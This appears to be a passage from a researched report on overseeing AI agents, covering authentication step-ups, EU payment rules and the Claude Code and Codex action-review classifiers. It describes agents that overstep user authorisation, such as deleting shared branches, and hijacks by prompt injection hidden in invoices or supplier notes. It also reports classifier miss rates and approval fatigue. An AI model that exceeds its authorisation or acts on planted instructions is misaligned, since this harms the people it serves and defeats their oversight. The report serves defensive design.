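Entra is easier to switch on than the AWS design but harder to adapt. A small company whose agents already have Entra identities could start with the template for high-risk agents in an afternoon. The AWS design could cover payees and amounts, but the company would have to choose the measurements, write the isolation steps and keep both up to date. A company can also use Entra to check who is signing in and its own measurements to cover what the agent does afterwards.

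### Vendors' descriptions and missing error rates

Microsoft rates the effect of blocking high-risk agents as low and tells administrators that legitimate agents won't be affected. That can't always be true, because Microsoft's "confirm safe" button exists partly to correct false positives. AWS says its adjustable bands produce fewer false positives than fixed thresholds, but gives no figures.

The guidance from both companies describes what the controls do but reports no recall, precision or false-positive rate, and no test with planted attacks. The controls may still work, but a buyer can't yet compare them with the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested, or estimate how many alerts would be real.

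A company can produce some of these figures itself. Microsoft recommends running blocking rules in report-only mode first, which shows what a rule would have blocked without interrupting the agents. Entra keeps its detections for up to 90 days, so the company can review a quarter's alerts together.

AWS recommends a quarterly test of the isolation steps, circuit breakers and evidence capture. This test could also help measure recall. If a company triggers it by hand, the company learns whether the agent stops, but not whether the detector would have noticed an attack. The company could instead start the test with a harmless simulated attack, such as having a test copy of the payables agent pay an unknown account.

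### How many security teams have baselines for agents

*Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of security professionals by Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security software. About half of organisations in the survey keep baselines for AI agents, compared with 76.2% for people's sign-ins. Over the next two years, 43% of respondents expected AI agents to receive the largest investment in behavioural monitoring, and no other answer reached 15%.

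Nearly half of respondents rated their organisations as not at all effective at establishing and maintaining these baselines, while about two in five chose very or extremely effective. The split may reflect different kinds of agent, since a payables agent with one job is far easier to profile than an agent that exists only for the duration of a single task. One security chief in the survey described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The team could see the network traffic but might struggle to tell which agent had caused it.

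About 72% of respondents believed their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities, such as service accounts and agents, than from people. Yet far fewer kept baselines for those identities than for people's sign-ins, which is a reason to treat their confidence with caution. Some may rely on fixed rules, which can work well for software with one narrow job. But respondents were rating their own organisations, and the sponsor benefits from interest in behavioural monitoring, so the survey is better evidence of demand for baselines than of how well they work.

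## Step-up challenges in OAuth and in European payments

When an agent that signs in with its own identity is flagged, Microsoft Entra can only block it. A milder response is to refuse a single request and specify what proof would make it acceptable. OAuth has had a standard method for this since 2023, and European banks have followed a comparable rule for online payments since 2019. Both were designed for human users, so they work best when someone is available to answer.

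### A refusal that specifies the remedy

In OAuth, the standard behind Drift's tokens, an authorisation server issues access tokens. The resource server, which holds the data or carries out the action, checks the token sent with each request. A token can stay valid long after the last login.

*OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023), the internet standard RFC 9470, lets a resource server require a stronger or more recent login. For the payables agent, the exchange would work like this. A clerk signs in at 9 a.m. and lets the agent act on her behalf. At 11 a.m. the agent tries to prepare a payment to a new payee.

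1. The agent's software sends the request with its current token.
2. The payment system refuses with status code 401 and the error `insufficient_user_authentication`. It adds `max_age="300"`, which means the clerk must have logged in within the last 300 seconds. It can also add `acr_values`, a list of acceptable login levels in order of preference.
3. The agent's software sends the clerk's browser to the authorisation server, along with these requirements.
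4. The clerk logs in, perhaps with a security key. The authorisation server issues a new token that records the time and level of the login.
5. The agent's software repeats the request with the new token.
6. The payment system checks the time and level, then accepts the request.

The recorded login time changes only when a person logs in again, so neither the agent nor a thief can update it by renewing the token. In the standard's sample token, the login took place two seconds before the token was issued, and the token lasts 2,800 seconds (about 47 minutes). A payment system that requires a login within the past five minutes would refuse that token for most of its life, while other systems could still accept it for routine requests.

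If the clerk has lost her security key, the authorisation server should return an error instead of a token based on a weaker login. Otherwise the agent could keep fetching tokens that the payment system rejects.

RFC 9470 lets the resource server decide when to issue a challenge. The RFC gives the example of a shop that requires a stronger login for purchases above a threshold it estimates dynamically. An anomaly score from a baseline could trigger the same challenge.

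Challenges also create some risks. If a server demands stronger logins from only some users, an attacker can learn which accounts are worth phishing. A malicious server could also misuse its ability to trigger login prompts. When an agent is connected to dozens of tools, one hostile tool has many chances to do this. A clerk who gets used to such prompts may stop asking what they are for.

The more serious gap for payments is that the challenge describes the login, not the transaction. Nothing in `max_age` or `acr_values` ties the new token to €4,800 or to account 9902. A hijacked agent could give the clerk a believable reason to log in, then use the next five minutes to pay someone else. *OAuth 2.0 step-up authorization challenge proto* (Lombardo, Babeanu and colleagues, 2025) proposed letting a server also demand details or proof of the authority a person has delegated. The draft was set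 to expire on 1 January 2026 and is not a standard.

### Extra permissions in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to software and data. The protocol's current access rules, *Authorization* (28 July 2026), include a "Step-Up Authorization Flow" that deals with permissions, known in OAuth as scopes. A token might carry the scope to read supplier records but not the one to change them.

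When an agent calls a tool that requires scopes its token doesn't grant, the server should refuse with status code 403, the error `insufficient_scope` and a list of every scope the operation requires. The agent's software combines these with the scopes it requested earlier, asks for a new token and tries again. After a few failed attempts, it should treat the refusal as permanent. The server can decide which scopes to require based on the call's arguments, so a payment system could require one scope for payments under €1,000 and another for larger ones.

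Software acting for a user should attempt this flow, but software acting on its own behalf may abandon the request. If the payables agent runs overnight under its service account, no user is present to consent, so the authorisation server would have to grant or refuse the extra permission by policy.

WorkOS, which sells login software, warns that the flow's name is misleading because the flow doesn't check that a person is present. In its example, a user connected an agent to a server three hours ago and granted it administrator access. The agent now calls a tool that deletes the production database. The permission is sufficient, so the call goes ahead, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no standard way to hold it until the user confirms. RFC 9470 would provide one, but the MCP specification doesn't list it among the standards it is based on.

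The flow can also leave an agent with more access than it needs. Because the new token combines old and new scopes, an agent that had to change one supplier record can keep that permission until the token expires. Bertocci and Campbell describe a better arrangement for login levels, in which the software keeps both tokens and uses the stronger one only for calls that require it. The payables company could do the same with permissions by giving the agent a separate, short-lived token for each change to a supplier record.

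A challenge is useful only if it reaches a person who can act on it. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that an MCP deployment can involve a user, a host program and several clients. A refusal may therefore pass through several pieces of software before it reaches the user. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a bug report from February, a user of the code editor Cursor found no way to grant a missing permission during a session and had to log out and start again. The report predates the July specification and concerns one version of one product, but testing for the same fault is worthwhile before relying on these challenges.

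### An approval request on a clerk's phone

An agent on a server can't easily send someone's browser to a login page. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) specifies an alternative called CIBA, in which a program requests approval on one device and a person gives it on another. Its examples include a bank teller checking a customer's identity and a shopper using a phone to authorise a payment at a till. An agent could likewise request approval from its server while the person responds on their own device.

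The program sends the authorisation server a request that identifies the person to ask, for instance by email address. The server replies at once with a reference number and contacts the person's phone. Meanwhile, the program can ask the server repeatedly for the result (poll), wait for a notice that the result is ready (ping) or have the server deliver the token directly (push). In an example from Ubisecure's *OpenID Connect CIBA authentication method Developer Guide*, the request expires after 600 seconds and the program polls every five seconds, so it would ask at most about 120 times.

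CIBA lets the program include a short "binding message" that appears on both devices, so the person can see that the two requests belong together. A clerk approving an overnight agent's request has no second screen to compare, so a code alone would mean little. A message such as "4800 EUR to 9902, invoice 7731" would be more useful because the clerk could check it against the invoice.

The program that makes a CIBA request also writes the message shown on the phone. If a hijacked agent makes the request, it could describe a harmless payment while preparing a different one. The payment system should therefore make the request itself, using the amount and account from the payment it is holding, while the agent waits for the outcome. The agent must also be unable to operate the phone.

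To prevent unwanted prompts, CIBA can optionally require a secret code from the user before the server contacts the phone. An unattended agent could supply the code only if the clerk had shared it, which would remove the protection. For the payables agent, a cap on prompts per hour would be more practical.

### Why the agent's own key proves little

The six cyber agencies recommend that agents present fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. Bayes' rule shows how much this proof should reassure a company that suspects a hijack:

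odds of a hijack after the check = odds before × (chance that a hijacked agent passes / chance that an unhijacked agent passes)

After a prompt injection, the payables agent still has its key, and its software signs whatever payment the model requests. A signature is therefore almost certain whether or not the agent has been hijacked, so it doesn't change the odds of a hijack. If the company thought there was a 10% chance of a hijack before the signature, it should still think so afterwards, even after a hundred more signatures.

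Someone who has copied the agent's token but not its key has almost no chance of passing the same check, provided the token works only with that key. A valid signature therefore nearly rules out this kind of theft as the explanation.

A check helps against prompt injection only if it is harder for a hijacked agent to pass than for a normal one. If a clerk approves 99% of genuine payments and 20% of fraudulent ones, her approval multiplies the odds of fraud by about 0.2, which reduces a 10% chance of fraud to about 2%. The 20% is an assumption, and a tired clerk might approve far more fraudulent payments.

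Four kinds of proof differ in what they establish:

| Proof | What it establishes | Against a copied token | Against hidden text in an invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh short-lived credential | the issuer recognised the program recently | limits how long the copy works | no help |
| Proof of unmodified code | the program matches an approved version | helps if the token works only with that program | no help |
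| A person's approval | a particular person accepted what the screen showed | helps if the person didn't expect the request | helps if the person recognises the fraud |
| A second system's record | a fact from a source outside the agent's control | helps if the thief's request conflicts with the record | helps if the payment conflicts with the record |

The NIST blog post *Back to the Future*, by two of the agency's identity specialists, recommends narrowly scoped tokens, each intended for a single recipient. It also recommends binding each token to the program it was issued to, as Okta recommended after the Drift theft. However, automatically renewing a hijacked agent's credential confirms only that the agent is still running.

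In attestation, one system checks that a program's code is unmodified before giving the program an identity. SPIRE, one of the tools that Booth and colleagues are considering for NIST's work, supports this. Attestation could detect a tampered payment tool or, if the company includes the agent's instructions in the check, a rewritten prompt. But an agent that reads a malicious invoice still passes the check, because the invoice is new input and changes neither the approved software nor the instructions.

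A check by a second system can catch problems that the agent's own proof misses. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether a payee's name matches the account number before sending a euro transfer. According to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026), the Bank of Portugal's service ran this check on 404 million payments in its first year. But if the agent copies both the name and the account number from a forged invoice, they may well match, because both belong to the thief, so the name should come from the company's own supplier record.

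### NIST's unfinished work on agent identity

Booth and colleagues invited comments on their draft between 5 February and 2 April 2026. Several of their questions concern step-up checks: what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to link its identity to the person who approves the action. The proposed project covers agents inside organisations, for office work, security, and software development and deployment. It excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, at least initially.

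The planned result is a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products. The project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists its status as soliciting comments. ("SI", short for "super intelligence", is the page's term for AI.) The centre has published a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and now takes feedback on a rolling basis. The payables company can use the list of standards but doesn't yet have a tested design to copy.

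NIST's blog post also cautions against asking people for approval too often. Attackers already exploit frequent prompts through "MFA bombing", sending login prompts until the victim accepts one. An agent that constantly asks for permission can also get people into the habit of accepting prompts, even with no attacker involved. One remedy is to have the person approve a plan for the whole task instead of every step. This plan would be similar to those in Shavit's experiment, except that a human accepts it first.

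Another risk comes from elicitation, an MCP feature that lets an agent ask the user for more information during a task. A hijacked agent could use it to ask for a password and then impersonate the user. MCP's rules warn against using elicitation for sensitive information. The payables company could forbid clerks from typing a password or code into the agent's chat, whatever reason the agent gives.

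### When European banks can skip strong authentication

Banks have faced a similar choice between checking every transaction and checking only the unusual ones. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out how they must apply strong customer authentication, which requires the payer to supply at least two of three kinds of evidence: something they know (such as a PIN), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). Authentication produces a code that the bank can accept only once.

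For an online payment, the code must also be specific to the amount and the payee. The bank must show the payer both, and changing either invalidates the code. This "dynamic linking" closes the gap in RFC 9470. If the clerk approves €4,800 to account 9902, a hijacked agent can't use her code to pay account 4471.

Strong authentication is the default, but Article 18 lets a bank skip it for remote payments that its monitoring identifies as low-risk. The bank must analyse each payment in real time and find none of the following:

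- abnormal spending or behaviour by the payer
- unusual information about the payer's device or software
- malware in any session of the authentication procedure
- a known fraud scenario
- an abnormal location for the payer
- a high-risk location for the payee

The first, second and fifth signs require a baseline for each customer. The bank must also combine the customer's spending history, other customers' payment histories, locations and abnormal patterns into a risk score for each payment.

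A clean result is still not enough. The payment must be below a size limit, and the bank's overall fraud rate for that type of payment must be at or below a ceiling:

| Largest payment exempt | Ceiling for remote card payments | Ceiling for remote credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of that type over 90 days. Fraudulent payments count even if the bank recovered the money. For credit transfers up to €500, the ceiling is €50 of fraud per million euros. A bank with €120 of fraud per million, or 0.012%, could use the exemption for transfers up to €100 but not for larger ones.

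A bank whose fraud rate exceeds a ceiling must tell its regulator immediately. If the rate stays above the ceiling for two consecutive quarters, the bank must stop using the exemption in that size range until the rate has been back within the ceiling for a quarter. Auditors check the model and the reported fraud rates at least once a year.

This gives the bank a reason to keep its detector accurate, which nothing in the Microsoft or Amazon guidance does. But the ceilings apply to fraud losses, and the regulation sets no limit on unnecessary challenges, so a bank could meet the ceilings by challenging nearly every customer.

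Article 21 requires banks to record fraud separately for payments with strong authentication and for payments under each exemption. Comparing these rates can mislead because banks exempt payments that already look safe, so low fraud among exempt payments may only reflect good selection. A fairer test would challenge a random share of the payments that qualify for an exemption, then compare fraud between the challenged and unchallenged payments. The payables company could run a small version by sending one routine payment in 50 to a clerk for a full check.

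### How an agent's payments fit the European rules

The regulation has no separate category for AI agents. It requires evidence about the payer or about a company's payment process, so a valid code doesn't show whether a person or an agent prepared the payment. Article 18 would cover few of the payables agent's larger payments in any case, because it stops at €500. Other provisions suit the agent better:

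| Provision | What needs proof | What can then follow without it |
|---|---|---|
| Batch approval | one code for the total amount and the listed payees | every payment in the batch |
| Trusted payees | creating or changing the list | payments to anyone on the list |
| Recurring payments | setting up or changing the series, and its first payment | later payments of the same amount to the same payee |
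| Dedicated corporate systems | the system's security, which must satisfy the authorities | payments that companies make through that system |

The last three are exemptions that a bank may offer but doesn't have to.

Batch approval suits an agent that prepares about 20 payments a day, because the clerk can approve them all at once. However, the regulation only requires the code to be specific to the batch's total and its payees. If the bank implements only that minimum, a hijacked agent could shift €1,000 from one listed supplier's payment to another's after the approval, and the code would still be valid. The company should ask its bank whether the code also covers each individual amount.

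A trusted list concentrates checks on the addition of a new payee, where payment fraud often begins. This is similar to Dang's finding that sensitive values need an exact list. But once a fraudulent payee is on the list, it can receive further payments without new proof.

Some users will be tempted to give an agent their banking password and a way to read the codes. The bank would then see a successful strong login and have little reason to suspect an agent. NIST describes the same problem for consumer services, which may struggle to tell an agent from the person whose credentials it uses. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in without passwords, is working on agent credentials tied to users' identities, but that work is at an early stage.

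A legitimate agent can also raise false alarms. If it begins making payments from a new server, it could trigger both the device and the location signs in Article 18. The alarms would be reasonable, since the bank has no baseline for the agent yet. A separate registered identity would let the bank build a baseline without mixing the agent's habits with the clerk's.

### The replacement law

The EU is close to replacing its payment rules. Negotiators reached a deal in November 2025, and member states' ambassadors approved it on 22 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The deal combines a new directive with a Payment Services Regulation that covers strong authentication. The Council adopted both on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, according to Council voting results reported in Berryman's *Two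 EU sites, two clocks* (2026). A European Parliament committee approved the regulation on 1 December, and The Portugal Brief reports that the final vote is due on 14 December.

Even if Parliament approves the law, most of it won't apply before 2028. *Ue*, a newswire report from Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, gives a phased start between 18 and 21 months after the law is published. The Portugal Brief gives 21 months after the law enters into force, and 27 months for the rule extending the name check to all credit transfers.

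Under one of the new provisions, which would suit agents well, customers will be able to set a maximum amount per payment or per period, and the bank won't be able to change it on its own. If a customer raises the limit through an app or by phone, the higher limit takes effect only after a delay, four hours by default. The customer can shorten the delay or turn it off, but that change is also subject to the existing delay. A fraudster who persuades someone to raise the limit can't empty the account immediately, so the customer has time to notice. The delay would also protect against a hijacked agent that asked for a higher limit.

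### Gates for the accounts-payable agent

The payables company can combine these methods into a set of gates. The payment system should enforce these gates outside the agent's control and write every approval message itself. The figures below are starting points for an invented company that pays by bank transfer and releases payments in a daily batch.

If nobody answers, what should happen next depends on how much harm a delay could do. Most invoices aren't due the same day, so the company can hold a doubtful payment overnight with little harm. A token used from an unknown network could do damage within seconds, as the exports from Salesforce showed, so the system should refuse the call without waiting for a person.

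| Trigger | Proof required | Who is asked | Time limit | Without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A normal daily batch | strong authentication for the batch, covering each amount and payee | payables clerk | end of the working day | the batch waits until the next working day |
| A call from an unknown network | a signature with a key that never leaves the company's server | the agent's server, automatically | 30 seconds | refuse the call, revoke the token and alert security |
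| A new payee, or a new account for a known supplier | a call to a number from purchasing's records, then approval of the exact amount and account | payables clerk | two working days | cancel the draft and return the invoice to the clerk's queue |
| An amount far above the supplier's usual range | approval on a phone that shows the amount, account and invoice number | payables clerk | 10 minutes, then one more request the next morning | keep the payment on hold |
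| The 30th payment in a day | a review of the day's full list | finance manager | end of the working day | hold the 30th and all later payments |
| An unapproved version of the model, instructions or tools | attestation of the program, plus confirmation of the change | deployment system, then the engineer responsible | one hour | keep the agent read-only |
| A request to export the supplier list | a login within the last five minutes, plus a manager's approval | the person requesting it and the finance manager | 10 minutes | refuse the export |
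| A request to raise the €5,000 payment limit | approval from two people, then a four-hour delay | finance manager and security team | one working day | leave the limit unchanged |

AARM's five decisions can cover most of these gates, mainly as deferrals and step-ups, but the payment system would have to add the fresh logins and signatures. The cost rule can help set the triggers, since the larger the payment, the lower the risk of fraud needed to justify a check.

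The supplier's phone number needs as much protection as its account number. An attacker who can change both in the company's records could answer the clerk's call and confirm the fraudulent account. The company should therefore let a new phone number trigger a check too, and make the confirming call to the old number.

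## Claude Code: human approval and automatic review of actions

Most of the payables company's gates end with a clerk or manager looking at a request, so they depend on that person's attention. Some of the best evidence on how people handle such requests comes from Claude Code, a programming agent that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. The AI company Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, originally had it ask the developer before most of these actions. Users approved almost everything, and in 2026 Anthropic gave most of the approval decisions to a second AI model.

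### Prompts, rules and a 97% approval rate

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the original arrangement, now called Manual mode. Claude Code asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or use the network. Developers can add three kinds of rule. An allow rule lets matching actions run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks matching actions in every mode.

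In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Careful reviewers can also have a high approval rate. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting work, so they do push back when they have something substantial to judge. But about 62% had turned off at least some prompts, either by using the mode that skips permission checks or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands.

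### A dangerous command among routine prompts

To measure directly how much attention people pay to approval prompts, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while the automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that the reviewer missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

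Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with habituation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked fastest. The testers were not protecting their own code, and Anthropic sells the automatic alternative, so the 13.6% catch rate may be lower than a developer would achieve on a real project.

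Developers describe the same habit in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But 63.6% said they checked more carefully when a request was unexpected, which supports saving prompts for unusual actions. These are self-reports, and people may misjudge their own attention. In interviews with 12 users of AI tools, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users were often unaware of their lapses in oversight.

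### Which actions pass freely

Anthropic's replacement for most prompts is called auto mode. It is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. It handles each action in a fixed order:

1. Claude Code applies the developer's allow, ask and deny rules.
2. It lets read-only actions and edits inside the project folder go ahead, apart from exceptions such as changes to protected files.
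3. It sends nearly everything else to a classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether the action may run.

Auto mode allows edits in the project folder without sending them to the classifier, because developers can review them later with version control, software that keeps earlier copies of the files. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to the classifier. Auto mode also suspends very broad allow rules, such as one permitting any Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

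### What the reviewing model sees

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups. Claude Code removes the results of those calls, so text planted in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. It also removes the agent's commentary, because a persuasive explanation might lead the classifier to a bad decision. A separate check scans tool results for planted instructions and, if it finds any, adds a warning before the agent reads the results.

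A quick first stage outputs only yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same evidence, much like the reviewer in Shavit's experiment.

The classifier mainly compares the action with what the user authorised. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code) and the agent tries to delete branches from a shared server, the classifier should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the local copies. The classifier also has a list of categories of dangerous actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, and a list of trusted systems.

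None of this requires a learned history of the agent's behaviour, so auto mode has no baseline for spotting a sudden rise in activity. The classifier also can't see tool results, so, like Shavit's reviewer, it couldn't check an account number against the invoice it came from.

Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push" (don't upload code). The classifier enforces a limit until the user lifts it, but the limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule.

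### False blocks and missed dangers

Anthropic published these error rates in March, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Test | Sample | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, from staff use | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The second stage removes most false blocks but also lets more overeager actions through. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

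In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as authorising the action. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history.

If ten of 10,000 calls were overeager, auto mode would, at these rates, block about eight of them and about 40 harmless calls, so only one block in six would be correct. That ratio would be poor if every block interrupted a person, but in auto mode the agent usually tries another approach, so a false block does little harm.

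Later tests produced better results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of three newer Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so this result is little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

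Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

### Repeated refusals and unattended runs

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. If the classifier doesn't return a decision, the action doesn't run.

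When a script starts a run, nobody may be available to approve actions. In March, Anthropic's design ended such a run when it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the agent keeps working, but the blocked action doesn't run.

This avoids losing hours of work over a false block, but it gives a hijacked agent more chances. If every attempt to leak data had an independent 5.7% chance of passing, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 69% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a classifier that blocks one version will probably block a similar one. Even so, the older rule seems safer for an agent that handles money overnight.

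Scripted runs now start in Manual mode unless the developer chooses another mode. In Manual mode, calls that need approval fail unless a rule or other software approves them. This mode would suit the payables agent, whose few permitted actions the company can list in advance.

### OpenAI's Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer, called Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works with a sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent can act freely. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other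 three it stopped to ask the user.

Codex gives its reviewer more evidence than Claude Code does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer typically sees relevant tool outputs and can look up missing facts itself. It could therefore check where an account number came from, but planted text can also reach it.

On synthetic tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of the main kinds of prompt injection. These figures are a poor basis for ranking it against Claude Code, because the two were tested on different sets. Its 99.1% approval rate on real requests is also hard to interpret, because Trębacz and colleagues measured it on actions that users had already approved. If those users approved actions without reading them, Auto-review may have repeated some of their mistakes.

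Trajectory Labs' evaluation provides better evidence that such a reviewer helps. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned the comparison, and OpenAI has since released a new version.

### Watching a run instead of approving each step

Experienced users had begun to give up step-by-step approval before auto mode existed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns for users with around ten sessions to about 9% for experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

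Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving steps to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the interruptions don't show that people were catching dangerous actions. In 32% of interruptions, the most common kind, users supplied missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more guidance.

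Watching an agent as it works is suited to tasks that take time and can be undone. A developer who sees an agent rewriting the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version, but a clerk watching the payables agent could do little about a payment that left the bank a second ago.

A compromise is to check at a few meaningful points. In a 48-person experiment, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming intermediate steps cut completion time by 13.54%, and that 81% of participants preferred it to confirming only at the end. This is probably because an early mistake can spoil all the work that follows. The results don't show that people caught more attacks.

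### What the approval screen should show

The content of an approval prompt matters at least as much as its timing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review played a part in 105. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code the file contains run.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four approval screens on 80 people, who made 960 decisions. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Text hidden in a supplier's note makes the agent copy full invoice rows into report.csv, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so only someone who knows what went into the file can see the problem.

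| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The consequence statement showed reviewers that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but didn't label the request a violation. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from organising it is uncertain, because the adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

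For the payables agent, a good message might read: "€4,800 to account 4471 for supplier 118, invoice 7731. The last 14 payments to this supplier went to account 9902." The first sentence gives the exact action, and the second shows what is unusual about it. A baseline could help here because the clerk reviewing the payment is unlikely to remember the old account number. But Hossain and colleagues tested statements about consequences, not about departures from past behaviour, so the benefit of the second sentence is an inference.

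The message shouldn't imply that the system has already checked everything. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how users perceive agent risks, found that security warnings can make people trust a system more.

### Fewer prompts and approvals that expire

Cutting the number of prompts saves time, but it may not improve decisions. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group decided on all 18 and approved 40.3% of the seven unwanted actions. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI reviewer had flagged, which included all seven unwanted ones, and approved 46.1% of those seven.

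Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit over a long working day. The prompts also described each action in the same words for both groups, so the second group, which saw fewer prompts, wasn't told why these ones deserved attention.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the rules didn't settle many decisions beforehand. They then approved 66.8% of the unwanted actions that reached them. Yan recruited extra people for this group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison with the other groups.

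*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attackers trying to cause approval fatigue or to show reviewers harmless-looking summaries. The payables company's cap on prompts and its rule that the payment system writes every message would help against both.

Approvals should also cover as little as possible. When a Codex user overrides a denial, the approval applies to that exact action for one retry, and the reviewer can still refuse. In Claude Code, a user who clears a block in conversation has to name the action and what makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers that action once. None of the experiments above tested expiring approvals, but approvals that don't expire have a known weakness, since some of the dangerous actions that auto mode missed followed an earlier approval of something similar.

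Salerno and colleagues warn that people may repeatedly approve actions because of fatigue or deadlines rather than a lasting preference. This is another reason not to treat every approved action as normal when building a baseline.

### The case for fixed approval of irreversible actions

A check that runs only on anomalies can't catch harm that looks normal, such as sending report.csv to the usual auditor. This is a strong reason to require approval for every irreversible action.

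*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends an explicit oversight rule for each sensitive type of action, such as transferring money, deleting data or changing permissions. High-impact actions would generally need a preview, a confirmation or explicit approval. These rules need not produce many prompts. Anthropic used an AI model to classify almost a million tool calls and estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible.

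Anthropic argues against laws that would require people to approve every action, because such laws would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position, but its tester study supports it. The argument is much weaker against requiring approval for the 0.8% of actions that are irreversible. Claude Code still allows fixed approval requirements, since ask rules force a prompt even in auto mode, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

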